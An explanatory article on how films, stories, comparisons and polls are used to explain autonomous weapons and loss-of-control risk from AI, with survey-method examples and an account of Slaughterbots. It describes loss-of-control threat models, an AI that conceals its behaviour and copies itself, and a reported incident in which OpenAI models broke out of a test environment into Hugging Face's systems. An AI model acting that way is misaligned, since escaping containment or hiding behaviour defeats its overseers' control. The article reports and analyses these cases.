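# Images, stories and examples for explaining catastrophic AI risk to the public

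## What the imagery is meant to explain

Illustrative imagery is any picture, film, story, comparison or concrete example used to explain a risk. In public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), scientists, campaign groups, journalists and AI companies use imagery ranging from photographs of drones to Hollywood robots. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Two dangers come up often. One is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

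Autonomous weapons and loss of control over AI are separate problems, but a picture of an armed robot tends to make people confuse them. A weapon that selects its own targets can still do exactly what its makers intended, and an AI system can escape its operators' control without using a weapon.

### Weapons that select their own targets

*What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, explains how such a weapon works. A person switches it on. Its sensors scan the surroundings, and software compares what they detect with a "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle or the movement of a person. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore does not know specifically whom or what it will hit, or precisely where or when. The ICRC (2026) still uses essentially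 this definition and notes that many states share it.

Nothing in it requires advanced AI. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and armed forces already have air defence systems that fire on incoming missiles automatically, generally away from civilians and under tight supervision. More recently, militaries have become interested in giving the same autonomy to armed drones that people now steer remotely, and in aiming such weapons directly at people. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN talks ended in November without a commitment to binding rules.

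A single mine or drone is not a catastrophe in the sense above, but speed is one way the harm could grow into one. The ICRC warns that these weapons can accelerate the use of force beyond human control and escalate a conflict unpredictably.

### AI systems that people cannot stop or correct

Loss of control has no settled definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published in February 2026, uses the term only for cases where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for such systems, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that this wording allows that control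 could be regained.

Stix and colleagues, at the research organisation Apollo Research, plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but containing it is possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The distinction matters when choosing an example, because anyone who presents a deviation as strict loss of control may be accused of raising a false alarm, a danger that Stix and colleagues raise themselves.

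The usual account of how people might lose control begins with misalignment, the researchers' word for a mismatch between what people intend a system to do and what it is disposed to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small case. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That is harmless, even comic. For a mismatch of this sort to end in disaster, the same review argues, three conditions would have to hold together:

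1. The system has capabilities that could undermine human control, such as concealing its behaviour, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other machines.
2. It has a tendency to use those capabilities in that way.
3. People have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm, for instance in energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing.

People may also passively cede control to AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such scenarios alongside those in which the systems actively undermine human control.

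Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some find extinction plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Singapore Consensus (August 2026) treats the findings so far as evidence about particular component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. Illustrators can therefore base parts of a loss-of-control scenario on real findings, but they have to imagine the rest.

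### Why both are hard to picture

In both cases what matters is the software, which has no visible body. A photograph of a drone does not show whether a pilot or a program picks its targets. Loss of control is even harder to photograph, since the likely setting is a data centre, a large building full of near-identical computers. This makes it tempting to give the software a body, preferably one with a face. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, suggests that such framing may make speculative agents and minds "intuitively vivid", but treats this causal claim as still needing to be tested.

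The worst outcomes have not happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a serious handicap, because people engage poorly with information they cannot relate to their own experience (psychologists call this the self-reference effect), and no one has experienced an AI takeover. The handicap is greater for loss of control than for autonomous weapons. Mines, which are crude autonomous weapons, have injured and killed a great many civilians, so a communicator can point to real victims. The real events closest to loss of control are far smaller than the catastrophe they are meant to illustrate.

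### Five kinds of imagery

The available material falls into five kinds, which differ in how much of what they show has happened.

A real incident is something an AI system or weapon has done, documented by its maker, its victim or investigators. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A near-future dramatisation puts invented people in a world much like the present, but with new technology that looks within reach, such as the palm-sized killer drones in the well-known short film *Slaughterbots* (2017). A speculative scenario is a story about future events that depends on capabilities or conditions not yet seen, such as *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a narrative. Borrowed fiction uses a character or plot that audiences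 already know from entertainment, especially the Terminator. The last kind is the comparison with a known danger, as in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

Comparisons are more common than they seem, because many read as plain description. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 of them, from "brain" and "tool" to "killer robot" and nuclear weapons, and shows that each comes with its own assumptions about what a government should do. Describing AI as a product, for example, makes product safety law seem the natural remedy.

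Each kind of imagery depends on a different assumption that the audience has to accept. With a real incident that was contained, they have to accept that a similar one might not be. With a dramatisation, they have to accept that someone will combine technologies that now exist separately. A speculative scenario depends on a whole chain of steps, and a sceptic may reject any of them. A comparison works only if the two things are alike in the respect that matters. AI might resemble nuclear weapons in the scale of possible harm but differ from them in almost everything else. Borrowed fiction offers a familiar picture but no evidence.

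That last advantage, familiarity, can come from films, history or daily life. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* have given the public reference points for loss of control, but they think these films also leave an impression that AI takeover belongs with superhero villains. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war, could draw on history. Its viewers knew the photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people then alive remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. In daily life, a parent can easily imagine a child coming to harm through a chatbot, and a worker can imagine losing a job, but neither thought explains how an AI system could escape human control. It is reasonable to expect these three sources of familiarity to affect an audience differently. Trippenbach and colleagues, who openly want to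 mobilise the public, base their case largely on general psychology. Their own message test compared themes such as jobs and extinction, but did not compare sources of familiarity.

### What an image can change

A film or a comparison might change at least six things in the person who sees it, so asking whether it "worked" is too vague. Understanding is how well the person grasps how the harm would come about. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think the harm is, and worry is how much it troubles them. Salience is how high they rank the issue among the problems they care about. Policy support is agreement with a particular law or treaty, and action is what they then do, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative.

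Ruth, an invented respondent, is a 52-year-old pharmacist who watches a five-minute film about a drone that selects its own targets. Before the film, she thought "autonomous" meant that a pilot was flying the drone from far away; now she can explain the target profile. Her estimate of the chance that such a weapon will kill civilians in the next ten years rises from 20% to 40%, and her worry rises from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale. But when asked to name the most important problems facing the country, she still lists hospital waiting times, rents and the cost of caring for her mother. She already supported a treaty, so the film could not win her support for one, and she writes to nobody afterward. The film succeeded with Ruth on understanding and worry but failed on salience and action, so a study's result would depend on which of these it measured.

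Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control over AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

### How researchers measure the change

To measure the film's effect on Ruth, a researcher would have to compare her answers after seeing it with the answers she would have given without it, and no one can observe both. A survey experiment compares groups instead. The researcher recruits, say, 1,000 people, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to the film or to a comparison, which may be unrelated material or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior fears, so the researcher can attribute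 to the film any difference in their answers that is too large to be explained by chance.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used the method on AI experts. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, including a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that left out existential risk, and it served as a baseline so that the effect of a warning could be separated from the effect of simply reading about AI. Researchers can use the same kind of comparison to test for side effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that such narratives raised people's concern about catastrophic risks without lowering their concern about present ones, which counts against a common objection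 to showing catastrophe at all.

It can also test framing, which means presenting the same subject so that one aspect stands out. LawAI recounts a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most participants in both groups favoured law-and-order responses, but the majority was smaller among those who read about a "virus", who were more likely to favour policies in the style of public health.

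A survey before and after an event is weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to grow, and rose from 93% to 96%. The event probably caused these changes, since little else is likely to have changed attendees' minds in that time. But they had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the effects of the arguments, the speakers and the mood of the room can't be separated. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate, while none of the self-described experts did and 20% of them lowered it.

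Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, give the formula: subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose people rate their worry from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation is 25, so that roughly two thirds of them fall within 25 points of the average. The comparison group averages 50 and the film group 55. Then

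(55 − 50) / 25 = 0.2 SD.

The statistician Jacob Cohen called an effect of this size small. It equals 3 IQ points, according to a Macmillan textbook. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one from the group with the higher average will score higher 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect, according to Graph Paper Diaries' *visualizing effect sizes* (2019). A small shift in the average can still matter at the high end. If the answers follow a bell curve, the share of people who rate their worry at 75 or more rises from about 16% to about 21%, or about 50 more people in every 1,000.

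An average rise of 5 points could mean that everyone became 5 points more worried, or that one person in five became 25 points more worried while the rest stayed the same. An effect of 0.2 is not unusually small, since Kim and colleagues cite 0.25 as the median in a sample of psychology studies. They also ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants and found that people who learn only the difference between two averages can greatly overestimate how well a treatment works. A campaign that announces a 5-point rise in worry without saying how widely the answers varied is likely to mislead its own supporters in the same way.

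## Choosing the goal and the harm to show

Anyone making a film or writing an article about AI risk has to decide early which harm to show and what people should know or do afterwards. Both decisions depend on what the audience already believes. Most recent polling comes from the United States, where a large share of the public thinks AI could end humanity but very few people treat it as a political priority.

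### What the public believes, and how it ranks AI

The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, asking about both AI extinction risk and their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. "Don't care" is too strong, since these voters only put two other issues ahead of AI.

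Expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to make a voter hardly more likely to rank AI highly as an issue. Of all voters, 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI highly, so about 2% do both. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. The other 4% who rank AI highly are between 5% and 6% of the 73% who do not think extinction likely. Because Jain gives rounded percentages, the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%, but even at 11%, about nine in ten of those who expect extinction rank two other issues above AI.

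Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken on 13–15 September, in which 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

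The figures of 27%, 63% and 73% come from different questions, so they don't show panic growing over one summer. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call that a moderate risk and could reasonably feel somewhat concerned, but would not call extinction likely.

Asking the same question at two dates gives better evidence of a trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals qualifies the November 2025 statement by Trippenbach and colleagues that they saw no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. The political split is still modest in Politico's figures, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters from the 2024 election saw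 at least a moderate risk.

The salience of AI, however, appears low. Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. In July 2026 fewer than 0.5% named the advance of computers or technology, compared with 28% who named the government or poor leadership and 12% who named immigration. The figure for technology never rose above 1% in the first seven months of the year. A person afraid of losing a job to AI might have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1% gave that answer.

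Gallup and The Argument both polled before the September warnings, so AI may have become more important to voters since then. In late October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. At the election, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That left around three in ten for all other issues combined. AI may have become more prominent among those issues, but it was not one of the main issues of the election.

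### Why people who expect a catastrophe rank it low

Part of the gap comes from the way pollsters ask. A respondent can call ten dangers serious but can put only two issues in a top two. A question about extinction also raises the idea with people who may not have thought about it all week, whereas Gallup's respondents have to name AI unprompted. And "likely" doesn't specify when, so a voter who expects extinction in the next century may still be more concerned about the rent due on Friday.

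Some of the gap probably reflects how people really weigh the danger. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion can then shift fast. Jain compares this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the court ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls beforehand showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority.

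The reaction to data centres fits this account. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same people, four months apart. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country as a whole did not rise (it was 42%, then about 40%). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that by November big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their community. Residents can object to the planning application for a nearby data centre, but they have no comparable way to act against extinction, so low efficacy, the belief that one can't help to prevent a threat, may explain as much as distance does.

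Each of these explanations requires different material. If people don't know when the danger might arrive, a dated scenario could give them a sense of that, and if they see no remedy, the film should show one. Trippenbach and colleagues think the problem is that the danger feels remote, and they recommend starting with harms closer to people's everyday lives. They ran a message test to support that advice.

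### A test of eighteen messages

The researchers wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 people across the United States which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling.

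Pollsters call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It is useful because it forces people to choose. On a scale of one to ten, many people would give nearly every message an eight, and the researcher would learn little. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical pharmacist from earlier, sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as best and extinction as worst. Those two choices show which message she prefers in five of the six possible pairs. Only the order of children and weapons is unknown.

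The simplest way to score a message is to count how often respondents picked it as best, subtract how often they picked it as worst, and divide by how often it appeared. The table uses invented numbers for a smaller test with one message per theme. Respondents answer 1,500 questions in all, and each message appears 1,000 times.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Best minus worst | Score |
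|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jobs | 400 | 150 | +250 | +0.25 |
| Children | 350 | 150 | +200 | +0.20 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 250 | 240 | +10 | +0.01 |
| Inequality | 200 | 280 | −80 | −0.08 |
| Mental health | 180 | 300 | −120 | −0.12 |
| Extinction | 120 | 380 | −260 | −0.26 |

The scores always add up to zero because each question produces one best and one worst choice. A score near zero, like the weapons message's, means that people chose the message as best about as often as worst.

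In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most similar scores, so the exact wording seems to matter less for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average of all. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero.

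Responses varied somewhat by age and politics. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's opening summary therefore overstates the results when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

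### What the scores cannot show

The biggest limitation is that MaxDiff scores are relative. In one town, the jobs message might persuade 45 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction message 40. In another, the jobs message might persuade two and the extinction message one. Both towns could produce exactly the scores in the table, so a campaigner couldn't tell from the scores whether both messages work well or both should be dropped. The scores also depend on which themes are tested. If jobs and children were removed, the average of the remaining themes would have to rise to zero, because the scores always average zero.

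Respondents predicted which sentence would move them most, so a slogan could rank highly without changing anyone's opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no messages, and they did not count petitions signed or letters sent. Their ranking of stated preferences is useful for choosing between slogans, but it is much weaker evidence that any of them would work.

Testing one-line messages also puts the harm that needs the most explaining at a disadvantage. Most adults already understand how AI could take someone's job, but very few could explain how people might lose control of an AI system, and a single sentence can't explain it to them. The themes might rank differently if they were tested with five-minute films. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be written about extinction, and the therapist message shows that one unlucky sentence can greatly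 lower a theme's result.

Autonomous weapons were not one of the six themes. The messages on weapons of mass destruction come closest, but fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon is a poor guide to how people feel about a drone that picks its own targets.

### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why talk of extinction might fail. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, from social psychology, reminders of death lead people to defend their self-esteem and their existing worldview. If so, a warning that everyone will die gets listeners' attention but then provokes them into dismissing it.

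The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every month reaches 4,096 after a year, but someone who assumes it will grow by the same amount each month as it did in the first expects 13. In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI development, so readers who underestimate compounding may find the pace absurd.

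The third is the self-reference effect, discussed earlier as the reason an AI takeover is hard to relate to. The original experiments found that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend it to whether people engage with an issue and act on it, which is plausible but goes well beyond the memory research.

The message test does not test any of these mechanisms, and the paper calls its use of the theories "inferential". All three predict that extinction will do badly, so its last place doesn't show which of them is right, or whether any is. The result could also have a simpler explanation, such as that respondents found extinction improbable or saw no point in signing a petition against it.

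Some of the results fit the theories badly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done poorly too, but they ranked in the middle. The children's theme also brought death to mind, since focus group participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press linked to chatbots. And the paper itself praises the nuclear-war film *The Day After* for its effect on the public.

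The self-reference effect explains the result better, but it is harder to apply to the oldest respondents, who were among the keenest on the jobs messages. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 73% of people aged 65 and over were not working, and only 8% were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. But if "personal" relevance includes other people's jobs, it is hard to say what it excludes. Among adults generally, 79% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), while 29% in the Annenberg survey were worried about their own. The jobs messages may have won more because people recognise job losses as a social problem than because they feel threatened themselves.

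A proper test would change one mechanism at a time. To test growth bias, for instance, researchers could give a random half of participants a short lesson on doubling before showing everyone the same extinction scenario. If misunderstanding growth is the obstacle, the scenario should be more effective among those who had the lesson. Trippenbach and colleagues call for controlled studies of this kind.

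### Whether talk of doomsday distracts

Some critics object to extinction warnings, whether or not the warnings persuade, because they fear that dramatic stories about the future draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now, such as discrimination and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this distraction hypothesis.

In three online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain were randomly assigned to groups that read different news headlines. One group read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's potential benefits. Everyone then answered questions about their worries. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and planned analysis were on record before the data were collected.

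As mentioned earlier, people who had just read about catastrophe became more worried about it but were no less worried than others about present harms. This is evidence against the distraction hypothesis, which predicts that such reading makes people less worried about present harms. Present harms remained the greater worry throughout. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks.

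This evidence comes from survey experiments, so it is stronger than the MaxDiff test on how a message affects people. Sample size also matters when a study finds no effect, because a small study can easily miss a modest one. Comparing two groups of 1,000 people estimates the difference between them to within about 0.09 standard deviations either way. Experiments of this size would have been unlikely to miss a distraction effect large enough to worry a campaigner, at least right after people read the message.

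The two studies are compatible, because headlines about extinction can raise concern about it even if people would rather sign a petition about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues used a method that could not have detected a rise in concern, so their study does not show that such messages do nothing.

The distraction hypothesis depends on something being scarce. Worry apparently isn't, because people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. But places in a ranking are scarce, and so are front pages, parliamentary time and research grants. An editor who runs a story on rogue superintelligence has one less slot for a story on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi studied readers, not editors or ministers, and their participants saw a few headlines in one sitting rather than years of coverage. Critics can still argue that institutions get distracted, but they can no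 longer assume that the public does, and it is now up to them to show where the attention went.

Communicators can show catastrophe without playing down present harms. Whether a film should include both depends on its purpose.

### Matching the harm to the goal

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people, and for that goal their evidence favours showing harm to jobs and children. They also studied Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with only a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" as the press covered Raine's death. Search data are a crude measure, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and few people would type "AI extinction" even if they worried about it. Still,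 the rise in searches for regulation suggests that some people who heard about Raine's death went on to ask what the law could do.

Jobs ranked first, but they may be a less promising harm to show than that ranking suggests. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about employment but seldom connected it with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A campaign that frightens such people about their jobs may lead many of them to take training courses. To get them to sign petitions, it would have to show why the problem is a matter for government.

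The audience matters as much as the theme. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed people in five countries and identified groups who were both concerned about AI and inclined to take civic action. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", worries mainly about its own work and finances. Another, the "World Guardians", tends to be older and better off. Its members worry less about their own jobs and more about the world at large, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in warfare. A film about autonomous weapons would suit this group better than the general public.

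When the goal is to inform people, popularity is the wrong way to choose the harm. Material meant to help viewers understand loss of control has to show it, however low it scores against jobs. It also has to account for what viewers already believe. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many viewers will therefore expect a human villain, and a film about loss of control needs to make clear early on that there isn't one. A film about autonomous weapons can work with that expectation, because somebody has chosen to switch the weapon on.

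Winning support for one policy is a different goal, partly because support is often high before people see any film. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy organisation, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people oppose an off switch in the abstract, so these results are weak evidence of how support would hold up against an industry campaign about costs. But with general agreement already this high, an advocate probably has little to gain from raising it further.

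Advocates have more to gain on questions that divide the public. Almost two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), but they disagree about the remedy. In Politico's poll, 48% would pause development and 31% would continue it. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered four options, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. An advocate of a pause has to persuade people who would settle for a slowdown, and so needs an example in which slowing down would not have been enough.

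A film that argues for a specific policy should show a harm that the policy would prevent. An off switch addresses the danger of an AI system that its operators cannot shut down. It would not help a translator whose clients have moved to a chatbot, so a film about the translator would be a poor argument for an off switch, however moving. Similarly, a film supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons should show a case where having a person decide on each attack would have made a difference.

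### What a campaign about jobs or children leaves unexplained

One objection to starting with harms close to people's own lives is that someone who joins a campaign because of jobs has learned only about that issue and will ask for policies that address it. Jain reports that voters would back a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. These policies may be good ideas, but they wouldn't make an AI system easier to stop.

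Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over a narrow harm can produce broad rules. For example, a government responding to chatbot-related suicides might introduce pre-release testing, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could later help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually merged into one agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and admit that a campaign might get no further than parental controls or age limits, or that the industry might dismiss it as a moral panic.

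Even if lawmakers did create the broad rules, somebody would have to decide what the tests look for. A child safety test checks how a chatbot responds to a distressed 14-year-old, while a loss-of-control test checks whether a system conceals its behaviour or copies itself to other machines. The same agency could run both, but a public that has heard only about children has no reason to insist on the second, or to object when a company lobbies to drop it. People who think the catastrophic risk is overstated will see less of a problem here, since rules that protect children are worth having anyway. But they might object to a campaign that talks about children while its organisers are thinking about extinction. A hidden agenda would not help persuade the 26% in Politico's poll who already regarded extinction warnings from AI leaders as marketing.

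One way around the difficulty is to use the near harm to explain the distant one. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, viewers see a system behave in a way its makers did not intend. A narrator could then ask what a similar failure would mean in a system with access to a power grid. The narrator would have to say plainly that the chatbot had not escaped anyone's control, and that the larger failure requires abilities the chatbot lacked. Trippenbach and colleagues gave each of their messages a single theme, so their test offers no evidence on whether an audience would follow the argument from the near harm to the distant one.

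## Showing what autonomous weapons do

The best-known film in support of a treaty on autonomous weapons is *Slaughterbots*, which was released in November 2017 and runs just under eight minutes. A leading military expert criticized it within weeks, and both the film and the criticism can now be checked against nine years of war and diplomacy. Researchers have also run experiments on what makes people accept or reject autonomous weapons.

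### How *Slaughterbots* came about

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a video because explaining the danger of autonomous weapons in words was not working. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled a senior US defence official who had consulted experts and announced that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI of the Terminator films. Russell was worried instead that if nobody has to steer the weapons, a few people can launch as many as they can buy, which makes a small drone a weapon of mass destruction.

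Russell wrote a one-page outline, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, paid for the production. The film kept little of the outline. Sugg, the director, says in his account, *SLAUGHTERBOTS*, that he shot the film as "found footage", as if bystanders and news crews had recorded the events, because earlier discussions with lawmakers had been "academic and dry". The production company created all the drones on computers and finished the effects in two weeks.

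The film opens with the head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, giving a talk. A palm-sized drone demonstrates evasive flying, recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into a mannequin's skull. The sales pitch, as quoted by Business Insider, is that "nuclear is obsolete" and that buyers can "target an evil ideology, right where it starts". Terrorists then get hold of the drones, and swarms attack the US Capitol and a university campus, killing lawmakers and political activists. At the end, Russell tells viewers that there is still time to prevent this, but not much.

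*'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones* (McDonald, 2017) lists facial recognition, automated targeting and armed drones as technologies already in use. Russell told Crowder that within a few months a team could build a single quadcopter that finds a particular person in a building and hands them a rose. A wartime crash programme might develop a miniaturised, mass-produced and armed version in less than two years. Russell said the engineering is easier than for a self-driving car because a weapon of this kind would still be useful if it failed half the time.

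The filmmakers invented the finished weapon, the factory that makes it by the million, the way it reaches terrorists and the lack of any defence against it. These are mostly guesses about what governments and criminals would do, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. The found-footage style makes it hard for viewers to tell the engineering from the guesses.

### Its showing in Geneva and its reach

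Russell and the Future of Life Institute screened the film in Geneva in November 2017, at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event during the first formal UN expert talks on these weapons. Common Dreams reported that the talks ended with an agreement to hold more talks, and that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda had joined the countries demanding a ban. Governments usually settle such positions before a meeting, so the film probably had little effect on them.

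*Slaughterbots* spread quickly online. It had over 2 million views by late December 2017 and, according to *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication, more than 70 million across several platforms by the end of 2018. A view may last a few seconds, and one person can account for several. The count is good evidence that people shared the film, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the danger better or changed their mind about a treaty. No published survey experiment seems to have tested the film itself.

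The same goes for the sequel, *if human: kill()*, which Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) announced shortly before another UN conference. In it, many kinds of groups have adopted the weapons. The filmmakers also present a specific remedy, the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Adding a remedy was sensible if audiences hold back partly because they doubt anything can be done, but whether it helped is unknown.

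### Scharre's objections and how they have aged

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, replied to the film in December 2017 in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote, but as an argument for a ban it "fails miserably". Scharre accepted that the technology was feasible. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which is also hostile to the film, quotes the four assumptions he disputed: that governments will mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep such weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

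Russell, Aguirre and colleagues (2018) answered in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* that mass production had begun. A US manufacturer was already making the Switchblade, an anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, and had added a launcher that holds several. In 2016 the US Air Force had released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and they flew as a swarm. The Switchblade needed a radio link and the Perdix carried no weapons, so neither was equivalent to the drone in the film. Russell and colleagues expected an arms race to produce weapons that combined the two.

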